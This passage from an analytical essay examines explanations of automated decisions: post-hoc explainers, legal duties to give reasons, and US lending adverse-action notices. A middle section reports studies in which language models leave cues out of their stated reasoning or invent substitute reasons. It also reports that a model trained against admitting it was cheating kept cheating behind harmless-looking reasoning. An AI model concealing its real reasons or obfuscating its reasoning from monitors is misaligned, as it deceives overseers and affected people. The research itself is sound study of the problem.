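Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should not rely on separate explainers for serious decisions. Methods such as LIME build a second, simpler model to imitate a complex one. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because if the simple model matched the complex one perfectly, nobody would need the complex one. If an explainer matches the original model in 90% of cases, the reader can't tell which 10% it gets wrong.

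Even a model that closely matches a system's outputs may use different features to produce them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that it may not, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A model that uses race can therefore predict COMPAS's outputs fairly well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history, but it would misdescribe how COMPAS computes them. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

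An explanation of a complex model has to be incomplete, but it can still be true. A lender's statement that "your debt added 3 points" can be exactly true of one case even though it leaves out the other 6 points. A counterfactual explanation can also be true, and anyone with access to the original model can check it by running the model on the changed input. The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a second model that stands in for the first, because the second model is meant to match the original in every case, but it doesn't hold for explanations of a single case.

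Prakken and Ratsma have a different reply. They take Rudin's worry to be that a second, worse classifier might distract users from correct predictions. Their program can't disagree with the classifier, because it makes no predictions and only builds an argument for whatever the classifier has decided. This answers the worry about disagreement but not the one about different features, which they concede. And because the program can defend any output, given a suitable precedent, its arguments reveal very little about why the classifier produced a particular one. Prakken and Ratsma conclude that the only way to find out which approach is right is to develop and test each.

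Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. She describes a three-rule model, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for error. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge who justified a bail decision from the correct facts might never discover that the score had depended on a typing error.

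*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the policy Rudin draws from this: nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Under such a policy, an organisation could at least take its stated reasons from the ones the model used, but would still have to choose which to state.

### Insincere explanations and the practice of courts

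Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call after-the-fact explanations "insincere by design". They object that an organisation presents a rationalisation as if it were the actual reason; they are not claiming that the algorithm has intentions.

They compare the explaining algorithm to a judge's clerk. A prisoner refused parole asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But the judge may never have considered the diploma, and may have released people without one on other days. The clerk might also have noticed that everyone released that morning wore a blue T-shirt. Only the clerk's background knowledge rules that out as a reason, and an algorithm like LIME has no such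 knowledge.

In Babic and Cohen's second example, an imaginary law school admits students with a neural network that uses their grades and their score on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The explanation is a straight line that approximates the network's boundary well for typical applicants but badly at the extremes. According to the line, an applicant with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who aimed for the lower figure would be rejected. LIME would fit a separate line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen think this is worse, because two rejected applicants who compared their explanations could find that each one's line would have admitted the other.

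This second criticism seems too strong. A curved boundary has different slopes in different places, so two local explanations can differ without either being false. The school misleads people if it presents a local line as its general rule. It could avoid this by stating how far from the applicant's scores the line holds.

Babic and Cohen also present arguments for the opposing view. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that people want decision-makers to give reasons that follow the rules of their community, and that these need not be the reasons that caused the decision. On this view, a bank whose opaque model refuses a loan could cite the applicant's low income, as long as the income is in fact low and low income is a legitimate ground for refusal. Mathilde Cohen, another legal scholar, argues that the law rarely requires judges to disclose what motivated them, and that it is usually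 enough for them to sincerely believe their stated reasons justify the result.

Appeal courts largely take the trial judge's opinion at face value and ask whether its reasons are legitimate, even though the judge may have had other motives. There are good reasons for this. The losing party can challenge the stated argument without knowing the judge's motives, and a sound argument for a ruling remains sound whatever those motives were. An appeal court would not object to Judge J basing an opinion on a ground that J thought sufficient but less compelling than another.

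Babic and Cohen give three replies. The first is that people use explanations to make predictions. They imagine a pilot who follows another aircraft closely and needs to know why it slowed down. If the lead pilot slowed because of thick cloud but gives a different good reason, the follower won't slow for the next cloud, and the two may collide. The second is that a legitimate reason can hide discrimination. Suppose a judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each opinion would look acceptable alone, and only a comparison would reveal the pattern. The third is that the law excuses judges from reporting their real motives partly because people often don't know their own motives. That excuse doesn't cover every algorithm, since a simple scoring model can be inspected to find the reasons for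 its output.

In the US administrative law case *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. If those grounds are bad, the agency's lawyers can't save the decision by offering better ones in court. The agency may still be able to reach the same result again for a better reason, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the 1943 ruling. The Court upheld that second decision in 1947.

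Chenery would count against an agency that let an opaque model decide and worked out the reasons only after someone sued. It would help less if the agency's software wrote a plausible justification at the moment of decision. The stated grounds would be on record in time, but the model might not have used them. The rule also binds only government agencies, not private lenders or law schools.

A justification on grounds other than those the system acted on seems reasonable if the only issue is whether the outcome was permissible and the stated ground is enough to support it alone. It isn't reasonable if people will use the reasons to plan their next application or to look for unequal treatment across cases, since both depend on what the system will do with other inputs. In either case, the organisation should say whether it is giving the reasons the system acted on or a separate justification.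 Babic and Cohen suggest that the clerk could honestly have said that nobody knew why the judge had refused parole, but that the refusal was defensible on several grounds and a diploma might have helped.

### Accurate networks that did not learn the law

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) tested neural networks and found that a system can reach the legally correct result nearly every time and still be far from using the legally correct reasons.

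They used an imaginary welfare benefit that Bench-Capon had devised for an experiment in 1993. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. To qualify, an applicant must:

1. be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man;
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
3. be married to the patient;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
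6. live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Steging and colleagues generated 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and added 52 irrelevant features to the 12 that mattered. They trained small networks on these cases, then tested them on new ones. They also built two test sets in which every applicant met all the conditions except possibly one, which was the condition on age and sex in the first set and the condition on distance in the second. A network could do well on these sets only if it had learned the condition in question.

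| Training data | Ordinary cases | Only age and sex in doubt | Only distance in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases | 99% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 cases | 99.8% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 2,400 cases, with refused applicants failing exactly one condition | about 96% | about 86% | about 86% |

Networks that got 99% of ordinary cases right got only 50% right when the result depended on distance. A network that approved everyone in that test would also score 50%, and Bench-Capon's networks had done this in 1993.

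This could happen because a refused applicant in Bench-Capon's original data failed an average of 4.1 conditions, so a network could spot almost all refused applicants without checking every condition. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly. The networks had scored well without learning the rules on age and distance, but they learned them almost perfectly when Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant features. Training on applicants who failed exactly one condition also helped a lot, and with 50,000 such cases one network scored 98.5% on the age test and 97.2% on the distance test.

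The researchers found the same problem in networks trained on part of real Dutch tort law, represented as ten yes-or-no facts. Under this law, a person must pay for damage only if the act is imputable to them, meaning that it was their fault or that law or common opinion makes them answerable for it. Networks that had seen nearly every combination of facts learned this condition. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98–99% on ordinary tests and 91–94% on a test where only imputability was in doubt. Always answering "must pay" would have scored 87.5% on that second test. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. Their accuracy figures imply a lower error rate, between about a half and three-quarters of those cases, but even at that rate the networks had mostly failed to learn the condition.

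Suppose a woman of 50 with £8,000 in capital applies for the hospital benefit, and the authority sends a letter refusing her because she is under 60. The stated reason is true and legally sufficient, so it meets Hadfield's standard. But a network trained on the first set of data probably refused her because of her capital. If another 50-year-old applies with £2,000, the network may well approve the claim, and the authority will have broken the rule it cited in the first letter.

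Equally accurate systems can also miss different conditions. According to *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a program called HeRo derived highly accurate rules from the welfare data, but those rules left out the contributions. A system's accuracy therefore doesn't show which legal reasons its output depends on. The special tests do, but writing them requires knowing the correct rules, and few real training sets come with a complete list of the rules that produced them. These experiments also used artificial data and very small networks.

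### Measuring what a language model leaves out

A language model can produce a fluent account of its own reasons, which a welfare network can't do. In a 2025 Jotwell review of Babic and Cohen's article, Nicholson Price notes that people can ask chatbots to explain their answers, but warns that the explanations may not deserve trust. Jotwell is an online journal about legal scholarship.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Researchers usually test such accounts like this:

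1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with an added cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the cue.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

If the cue caused the change, it is a necessary reason in the sense defined earlier. A single changed answer does not quite prove that it did, since some models give different answers to the same question when asked again.

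Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left the cue out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting cues, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning may still be better in this respect than those that don't, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned cues significantly more often.

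Other influences are part of the question itself. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman described as helpful and good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never sex. In one explanation before the swap, the model credited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and in one after the swap, it credited the older woman's greater experience.

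Each of those explanations could pass as a decent justification. A reader can detect the bias only by comparing the two versions, as with the judge who cited remorse only against Black defendants.

Matton and colleagues turn the comparison into a measure. For each concept in a question, such as age or sex, they estimate two quantities:

- **Causal effect:** how far the model's distribution of answers shifts, on average, when they change that concept alone. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
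- **Implied effect:** how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts. A second language model lists the concepts and writes the altered questions, and a statistical model pools information across similar concepts to reduce the number of trials needed. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of bias and safety measures. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

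The correlation between concepts' causal effects and how often explanations mention them can be high even when most explanations leave out the main reason. If three concepts have causal effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the explanations mention them 20%, 10% and 0% of the time, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though four in five explanations omit the most influential concept. The correlation is a sensible test of whether a model's explanations favour the influential concepts over the others, but it is a poor measure of how many influences they leave out.

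Young's own study is much larger than Chen and colleagues', covering 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

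These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and then had three other models judge the unclear cases, gave 82.6% for the same responses. For the cue about the professor's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. A phrase search counts any remark about what the professor believes, while Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on that belief. A model that mentions the professor and then argues independently for the same option has disclosed the cue but not its influence.

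Young also found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of cues, nearly twice the 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Quoting any one of these figures as the rate at which language models omit their reasons would be unwise.

The most relevant result for ordinary users is that acknowledgments of the cue appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the final answers. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found some mention of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so someone who read only that model's answers would not have learned that a cue was involved.

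### Asking the model directly

If an explanation leaves something out, an obvious remedy is to ask about it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, did this in a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials, where the models were given hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them.

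That goes beyond the evidence, because the 20.7% includes trials in which the hint made no difference. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. The model correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. Most people would also leave out a false suggestion they hadn't followed.

The 99.4% figure is also doubtful. Mehta acknowledges that models may say they noticed a hint simply because someone asked. The figure is hard to reconcile with the breakdown of results, which lists 317 trials in which a model followed the hint, didn't mention it and then denied noticing it. The percentages for the follow-up question imply only about 33 denials in total.

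In Mehta's study, telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they mentioned hints. Instructing them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment. In a separate test, however, this instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and increased the share of trials in which models followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. When the models received the instruction but no hint, Mehta counted false reports in 68.2% of trials. That figure may be too high, because the automatic count looked for words such as "hint" and could have included responses that correctly said there were no hints.

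In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had firmer control over the reason the model acted on, because they wrote it themselves. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

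| | Still listed the item: extreme reason | Still listed the item: plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

All three models listed the item more than 99% of the time when no reason was inserted, so the inserted text clearly changed the output. But the models' explanations seldom included the extreme reasons. They gave substitutes, such as covering a range of scientific fields. These substitutes are inventions rather than omissions, in the terms set out at the start.

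The disclosure rates for plausible reasons are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every response with an inserted reason, which would include responses that had listed the item after all and so had no omission to explain. If none of those responses counted as disclosures, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where it left the item out, not 35.3%. The same correction raises the rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%.

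### Concealment, limited self-knowledge or brevity

A model's explanation could leave out an influence for more ordinary reasons than hiding or suppression, the terms researchers often use for these omissions. The most innocent reason is brevity, which explains the GDP example well. Brevity could also explain some of the gap between reasoning and final answers in Young's study, since people don't usually want every step repeated in the answer. But one model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the cue in 79.9% of its final answers, so the questions themselves didn't prevent models from mentioning it.

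Brevity poorly explains why a model would omit the cue that decided its answer but include other details, such as age and skills in the nursing explanations. Chen and colleagues also found that explanations that omitted the cue were longer, which is further evidence against brevity as the reason.

Limited self-knowledge fits the nursing case better. The model's preference for women may come from small effects throughout its processing that don't appear in its written reasoning. People can be similarly unaware of their reasons, as Babic and Cohen say of judges who sincerely misreport their motives. They claim that algorithms have no such excuse, which is true of a simple scoring model but not obviously of a language model. The excuse is much less convincing when the influence appears in the model's written reasoning, as it did in most of Young's cases. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples,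 a model accurately described the inserted instruction when asked, so a model could evidently report it.

The evidence conflicts on whether models omit the worst influences most often, as we would expect if they were concealing embarrassing ones. Hao and colleagues' models disclosed hatred of humans far less often than milder reasons. In Young's study, however, models acknowledged answers obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

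Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it was giving substitute reasons. The activity correlated most strongly with a pattern associated with flattery (up to 0.56) and less strongly with one associated with dishonesty (up to 0.41). These are the highest values across the 50 questions, not averages, and they come from the smallest of the three models. The results suggest that the model was producing answers a user would like to hear, which needn't mean it was trying to deceive.

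There is better evidence that training can produce something that works like concealment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on its tasks. The model largely stopped stating openly that it was cheating, but it kept cheating while its reasoning looked harmless. Limited self-knowledge and a general preference for short answers can't easily explain this change, because it followed from a penalty on what the model wrote. Baker and colleagues warn against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

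How to fix an omission depends on its cause. If the model left out a reason only to be brief, a follow-up question may recover it. If the model can't report the influence, it will answer with a guess. If training has discouraged it from mentioning the influence, further training against bad explanations could make the problem harder to see. Changing the input reveals the influence in all three cases because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. For example, an employer can find the bias by swapping the sexes of the two nurses and running the question 100 times.

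## Legal duties to state the main reasons

People turned down by a model usually can't rerun it with different inputs, so they depend on what the law requires the organisation to disclose, which is rarely a full account. Courts, planning inspectors and lenders must all give their main reasons, and the rules differ mostly in what each may leave out.

### What the reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, study why the law requires reasons and group the benefits by who receives them. People who have to give reasons tend to make better decisions. The person affected is recognised as someone able to judge the decision and has a fairer chance to contest it. The institution gains authority, because giving reasons makes it answerable, helps people accept its decisions and guides their future behaviour.

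Each purpose calls for a different selection of reasons. The loan applicant who scored 9 risk points can correct a mistake only if the notice includes the factor that contains it. To reapply successfully, the applicant needs to know which factors they can change. Other borrowers looking for guidance would learn most from the limit of 7 and the points for each factor. Requiring someone to write a notice might make decisions more careful, even if nobody reads it.

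Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations of AI systems can do most of this. A model doesn't contemplate the consequences of its predictions and feels no social pressure, so a duty to explain won't make it more careful. They conclude that such explanations are instead good at persuading people to trust the system, whether or not it deserves trust. They urge regulators to reconsider the right to explanation.

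They are right about the model, but people choose what goes into it, and those people can feel pressure. When Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusals, it expected the requirement to reduce discrimination, according to the legislative history recounted by Shanklin and colleagues. A lender that had to write "race" in its letters would have a strong incentive to keep race out of its model. But that incentive disappears if the lender can substitute a more respectable reason, so the requirement serves this purpose only if lenders must report what the model actually used.

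### What a court may leave unanswered

The European Court of Human Rights has developed a rule on omissions through its cases on Article 6 of the human rights convention, which guarantees a fair hearing. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a nurse with a law degree claimed three million pesetas from an alleged client for out-of-court work he said he had done, such as checking for debts secured on a piece of land. The alleged client denied hiring him, and the trial judge found that he had not proved he did the work. The appeal court adopted the judge's findings and added that nothing in the file showed he had acted as counsel in the court proceedings over the land, although he might have done some out-of-court work.

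His claim was specifically for out-of-court work. He complained that the appeal court had not answered his arguments. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, agreed by 22 votes to 8, but the Court unanimously rejected the complaint. It held that Article 6 obliges courts to give reasons, but not "a detailed answer to every argument", and that an appeal court may simply endorse the lower court's reasons. The judges conceded that a fuller statement might have been desirable.

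The appeal court's remarks addressed a claim he had not made, so they would have been a poor justification on their own. They were enough because he already had the trial judge's longer judgment, which addressed his actual claim. A short explanation is much easier to defend when the reader also has a full one.

The Court had found against Spain in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), where no lower court had supplied the missing reasons. According to *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, an Estonian guide to the Court's cases from inimoigustegiid.ee, a landlord sued over machines that a tenant kept on the premises. The tenant replied that the machines had been there for almost 28 years and that the landlord had only 15 years to sue. The Spanish court ruled for the landlord without deciding whether the claim was too late. If it was, the landlord should have lost, however strong the rest of the case.

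*Melgarejo Martinez de Abellanosa v. Spain* (2021) concerned a similar gap. A Spanish court allowed proceedings over the surcharge and interest on a tax debt to continue without explaining why, even though the debt itself was void. According to the summary in *Lack of reasoning of a tax court regarding the basic claim*, the Court held that judges must reply specifically and explicitly to any argument decisive for the outcome. This is close to the idea of a necessary reason. In *Ruiz Torija*, for example, the landlord could win only if the time limit had not expired, so the Spanish court could not omit that finding.

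In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bernhardt*, the judge argued that the Court was interfering too much. He thought national courts need considerable flexibility in selecting the essential arguments and reasons, and that an international court should object only when they have more or less obviously ignored an essential argument. Otherwise the international court would have to investigate national law in detail to find out whether the missing argument mattered. AI systems raise the same difficulty, because nobody can tell whether an omitted factor was decisive without access to the model or its outputs. But this difficulty seems a better reason to give someone that access than to trust the system's selection.

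### An inspector's letter about a mobile home

English law allows similar omissions in planning decisions. In 2004 the House of Lords considered *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter*, which concerned a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy who had lived on her own land since 1985 without planning permission. The land was in the Green Belt, where policy allowed a home like hers only in "very special circumstances". One inspector turned her down in 1998, but a later one let her keep her mobile home there for as long as she needed it. He gave three reasons: her status as a Gypsy, her chronic ill health and the lack of anywhere else to go. He explained that her health had worsened since 1998 and that the council's sites were now full.

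The Court of Appeal quashed this decision because it wanted a much fuller analysis and objected that the letter did not consider the unlawfulness of her occupation. The House of Lords restored the permission. Lord Brown, with whom the other four judges agreed, wrote that reasons must show what the inspector concluded on the "principal important controversial issues" but need not refer to every material consideration. He thought the unlawfulness had little relevance, because Mrs Porter was not relying on how long she had lived there. He added that even if it was relevant, it was not a main issue, and the inspector had plainly known about it, since the letter summarised her planning history.

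The unlawfulness counted against the decision, so the letter was a partial justification. The judges accepted it as one, but they would not have accepted every omission. Lord Brown drew on an earlier case in which poor reasons can harm people in three ways: by leaving serious doubt about whether the decision was lawful, by preventing a refused developer from judging the chances of a different application, or by preventing an opponent from seeing what the decision means for future ones. Anyone who challenges the reasons has to show substantial harm. This test is a sensible way to judge a selection because it depends on what readers need to do with the reasons, not on how many there are.

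It would be too lenient for lending, however. Lord Brown pointed out that decision letters address parties who are "well aware of the issues involved and the arguments advanced". The council had fought Mrs Porter for years and knew every point the inspector left out. A loan applicant has heard no arguments and may not know which factors the lender considers, let alone which ones were close calls.

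### What US lenders must disclose

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation requires the statement of reasons to indicate the principal ones. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

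The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency mainly responsible for these rules, publishes an official interpretation. Four points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* determine how selective a notice can be:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
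- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The figure of four reasons is therefore advice about how much readers will take in, and a lender with five principal reasons would have to give all five. Lenders customarily treat four as a limit anyway.

The first point makes this a duty to explain, in the sense used here, and not only to justify. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, the lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The bank in the previous section cited low income as a legitimate ground without knowing whether its model had used it, so it would not meet this standard.

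The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If the scoring system refused it, the lender must report factors from the score. If the application passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused it, the reasons must be ones the employee reviewed. If it fell into a grey band and an employee refused it after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and that assessment. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must include it in the notice. Disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

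The last of the four points makes the notice much less useful. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and most people would guess that theirs was too short. "Number of accounts" would be harder to interpret. An applicant who closed two accounts to improve their chances could instead reduce them if the model gave higher scores for having more accounts.

### Two approved ways to choose, and two different notices

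The CFPB gives lenders two example methods for choosing which reasons to report from a credit score. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. In the other, the lender uses the average among all applicants instead. The CFPB also accepts any method that produces results substantially similar to either.

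The two can give different results for the applicant with 9 risk points. The averages below are invented. High scores are bad in this system, so an applicant falls short by scoring above the average.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just approved | Excess | Average, all applicants | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Missed payment | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
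| Short credit history | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Recent applications | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Change of address | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under the first method, which compares the applicant with people who only just got a loan, a lender that gives two reasons would name the short credit history and the debt. Those people often had debts and missed payments too, but their credit histories were usually longer. The second method compares the applicant with all applicants, most of whom have never missed a payment, so the lender would name the missed payment and the debt.

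The original notice named the debt and the missed payment, so it follows an approved method, but it omits the factor that most distinguished this applicant from people who just qualified. The ban on excluding a principal reason does little to prevent this if the lender's chosen method also determines which reasons are principal. Adding a third reason would solve the problem, because both methods rank the same three factors highest, and removing any one of them would have secured the loan. The CFPB does not object to four reasons, so a lender has little excuse for stopping at two.

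The first method also seems better. An applicant who asks why the lender refused them wants to know how they differed from people who got the loan, and the second method's comparison group includes many people who did not.

### Withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

Both methods date from simpler scoring systems, in which each factor has its own score. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance on models that don't work that way, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this and other CFPB documents made clear that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms.

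The CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents on May 12, 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes this circular. The duty remains in force because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, but the withdrawal left lenders without the agency's clearest statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from it.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ends liability under the regulation for policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The agency received about 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

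The rule did not amend section 1002.9, which contains the duty to notify. One of the rule's revised comments restates that duty for people who don't qualify for a special credit programme. The CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of refusal among its topics.

Two civil-rights and community-development groups sued over the rule on October 29, 2026. They challenge the three changes above, so their suit does not affect the notice duty (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second suit over the rule.

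The changes may still affect how useful the notices are. Applicants could previously challenge a neutral policy by showing that it fell more heavily on one group and had no legitimate business justification, but they now need evidence of intent. One notice is poor evidence of intent, just as one ruling would be in the case of the judge who cited a lack of remorse only against Black defendants. Comparing many notices would help, but on May 1, 2026 the CFPB also removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans.

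States can also impose their own duties. Colorado's 2024 AI law would require organisations to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as lending, jobs and housing, and to describe how much an AI system contributed. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. The law may change again, so its original text and dates are not a reliable guide.

### When the largest contributions are the wrong reasons

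Shanklin and colleagues test the federal duty against a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The method groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with the score of someone the lender would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

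In their example of how this can mislead, the model's score is the log-odds of default, which rises with the chance that the borrower won't repay. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to the score, but either one alone adds nothing. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3. Inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, add 2.5.

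The short history adds the full 4 in the half of the possible orders where it comes after the high utilization, and nothing in the half where it comes first. Its average contribution is therefore 2, and so is utilization's.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
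| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But improving either omitted factor would lower the score more than improving either listed one, because the penalty of 4 applies only when both omitted factors are present. If the utilization figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The harm is clearer if we suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 points above that of the approved profile. The applicant's score is 9.5 points above it. Correcting only the utilization figure would reduce the gap to 5.5 and secure the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would leave a gap of 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave a gap of 7, so neither would be enough.

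Ranking factors by how much the score would fall if each one improved alone does not solve the problem either, as Shanklin and colleagues explain. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking therefore gives neither factor any credit, however large the penalty. The same problem arose with the passport and the confirmed contract, since each was enough on its own to defeat the buyer's objection.

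The ranking also gives a poor result in the original example. It would put credit history and utilization in the notice, but they share one penalty, so an applicant who improved both would gain only 4. Improving delinquency and inquiries would gain 5.5. The best pair has one reason from each group, such as utilization and delinquency, and improving both would gain 7. Scoring reasons separately and taking the top few therefore doesn't always produce a good list.

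The Shapley value also can't distinguish between the two kinds of penalty. If either factor alone triggers a penalty of 4, whichever comes first in the order adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 2. But the applicant has to fix both factors to remove this penalty, whereas fixing one is enough when the penalty requires both. Naming the two factors wouldn't show which situation applies, and the lender has no duty to explain how they affected the decision. The lender could make this clear with a short sentence such as "improving either of these would remove the penalty".

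### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

The notice in this example is very unhelpful even though it is accurate about the factors the model used. Shanklin and colleagues think this is because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must represent the model accurately, but a list of factors doesn't specify what it claims about the model.

With the limit of 6, we can read "delinquency and inquiries" in at least three ways:

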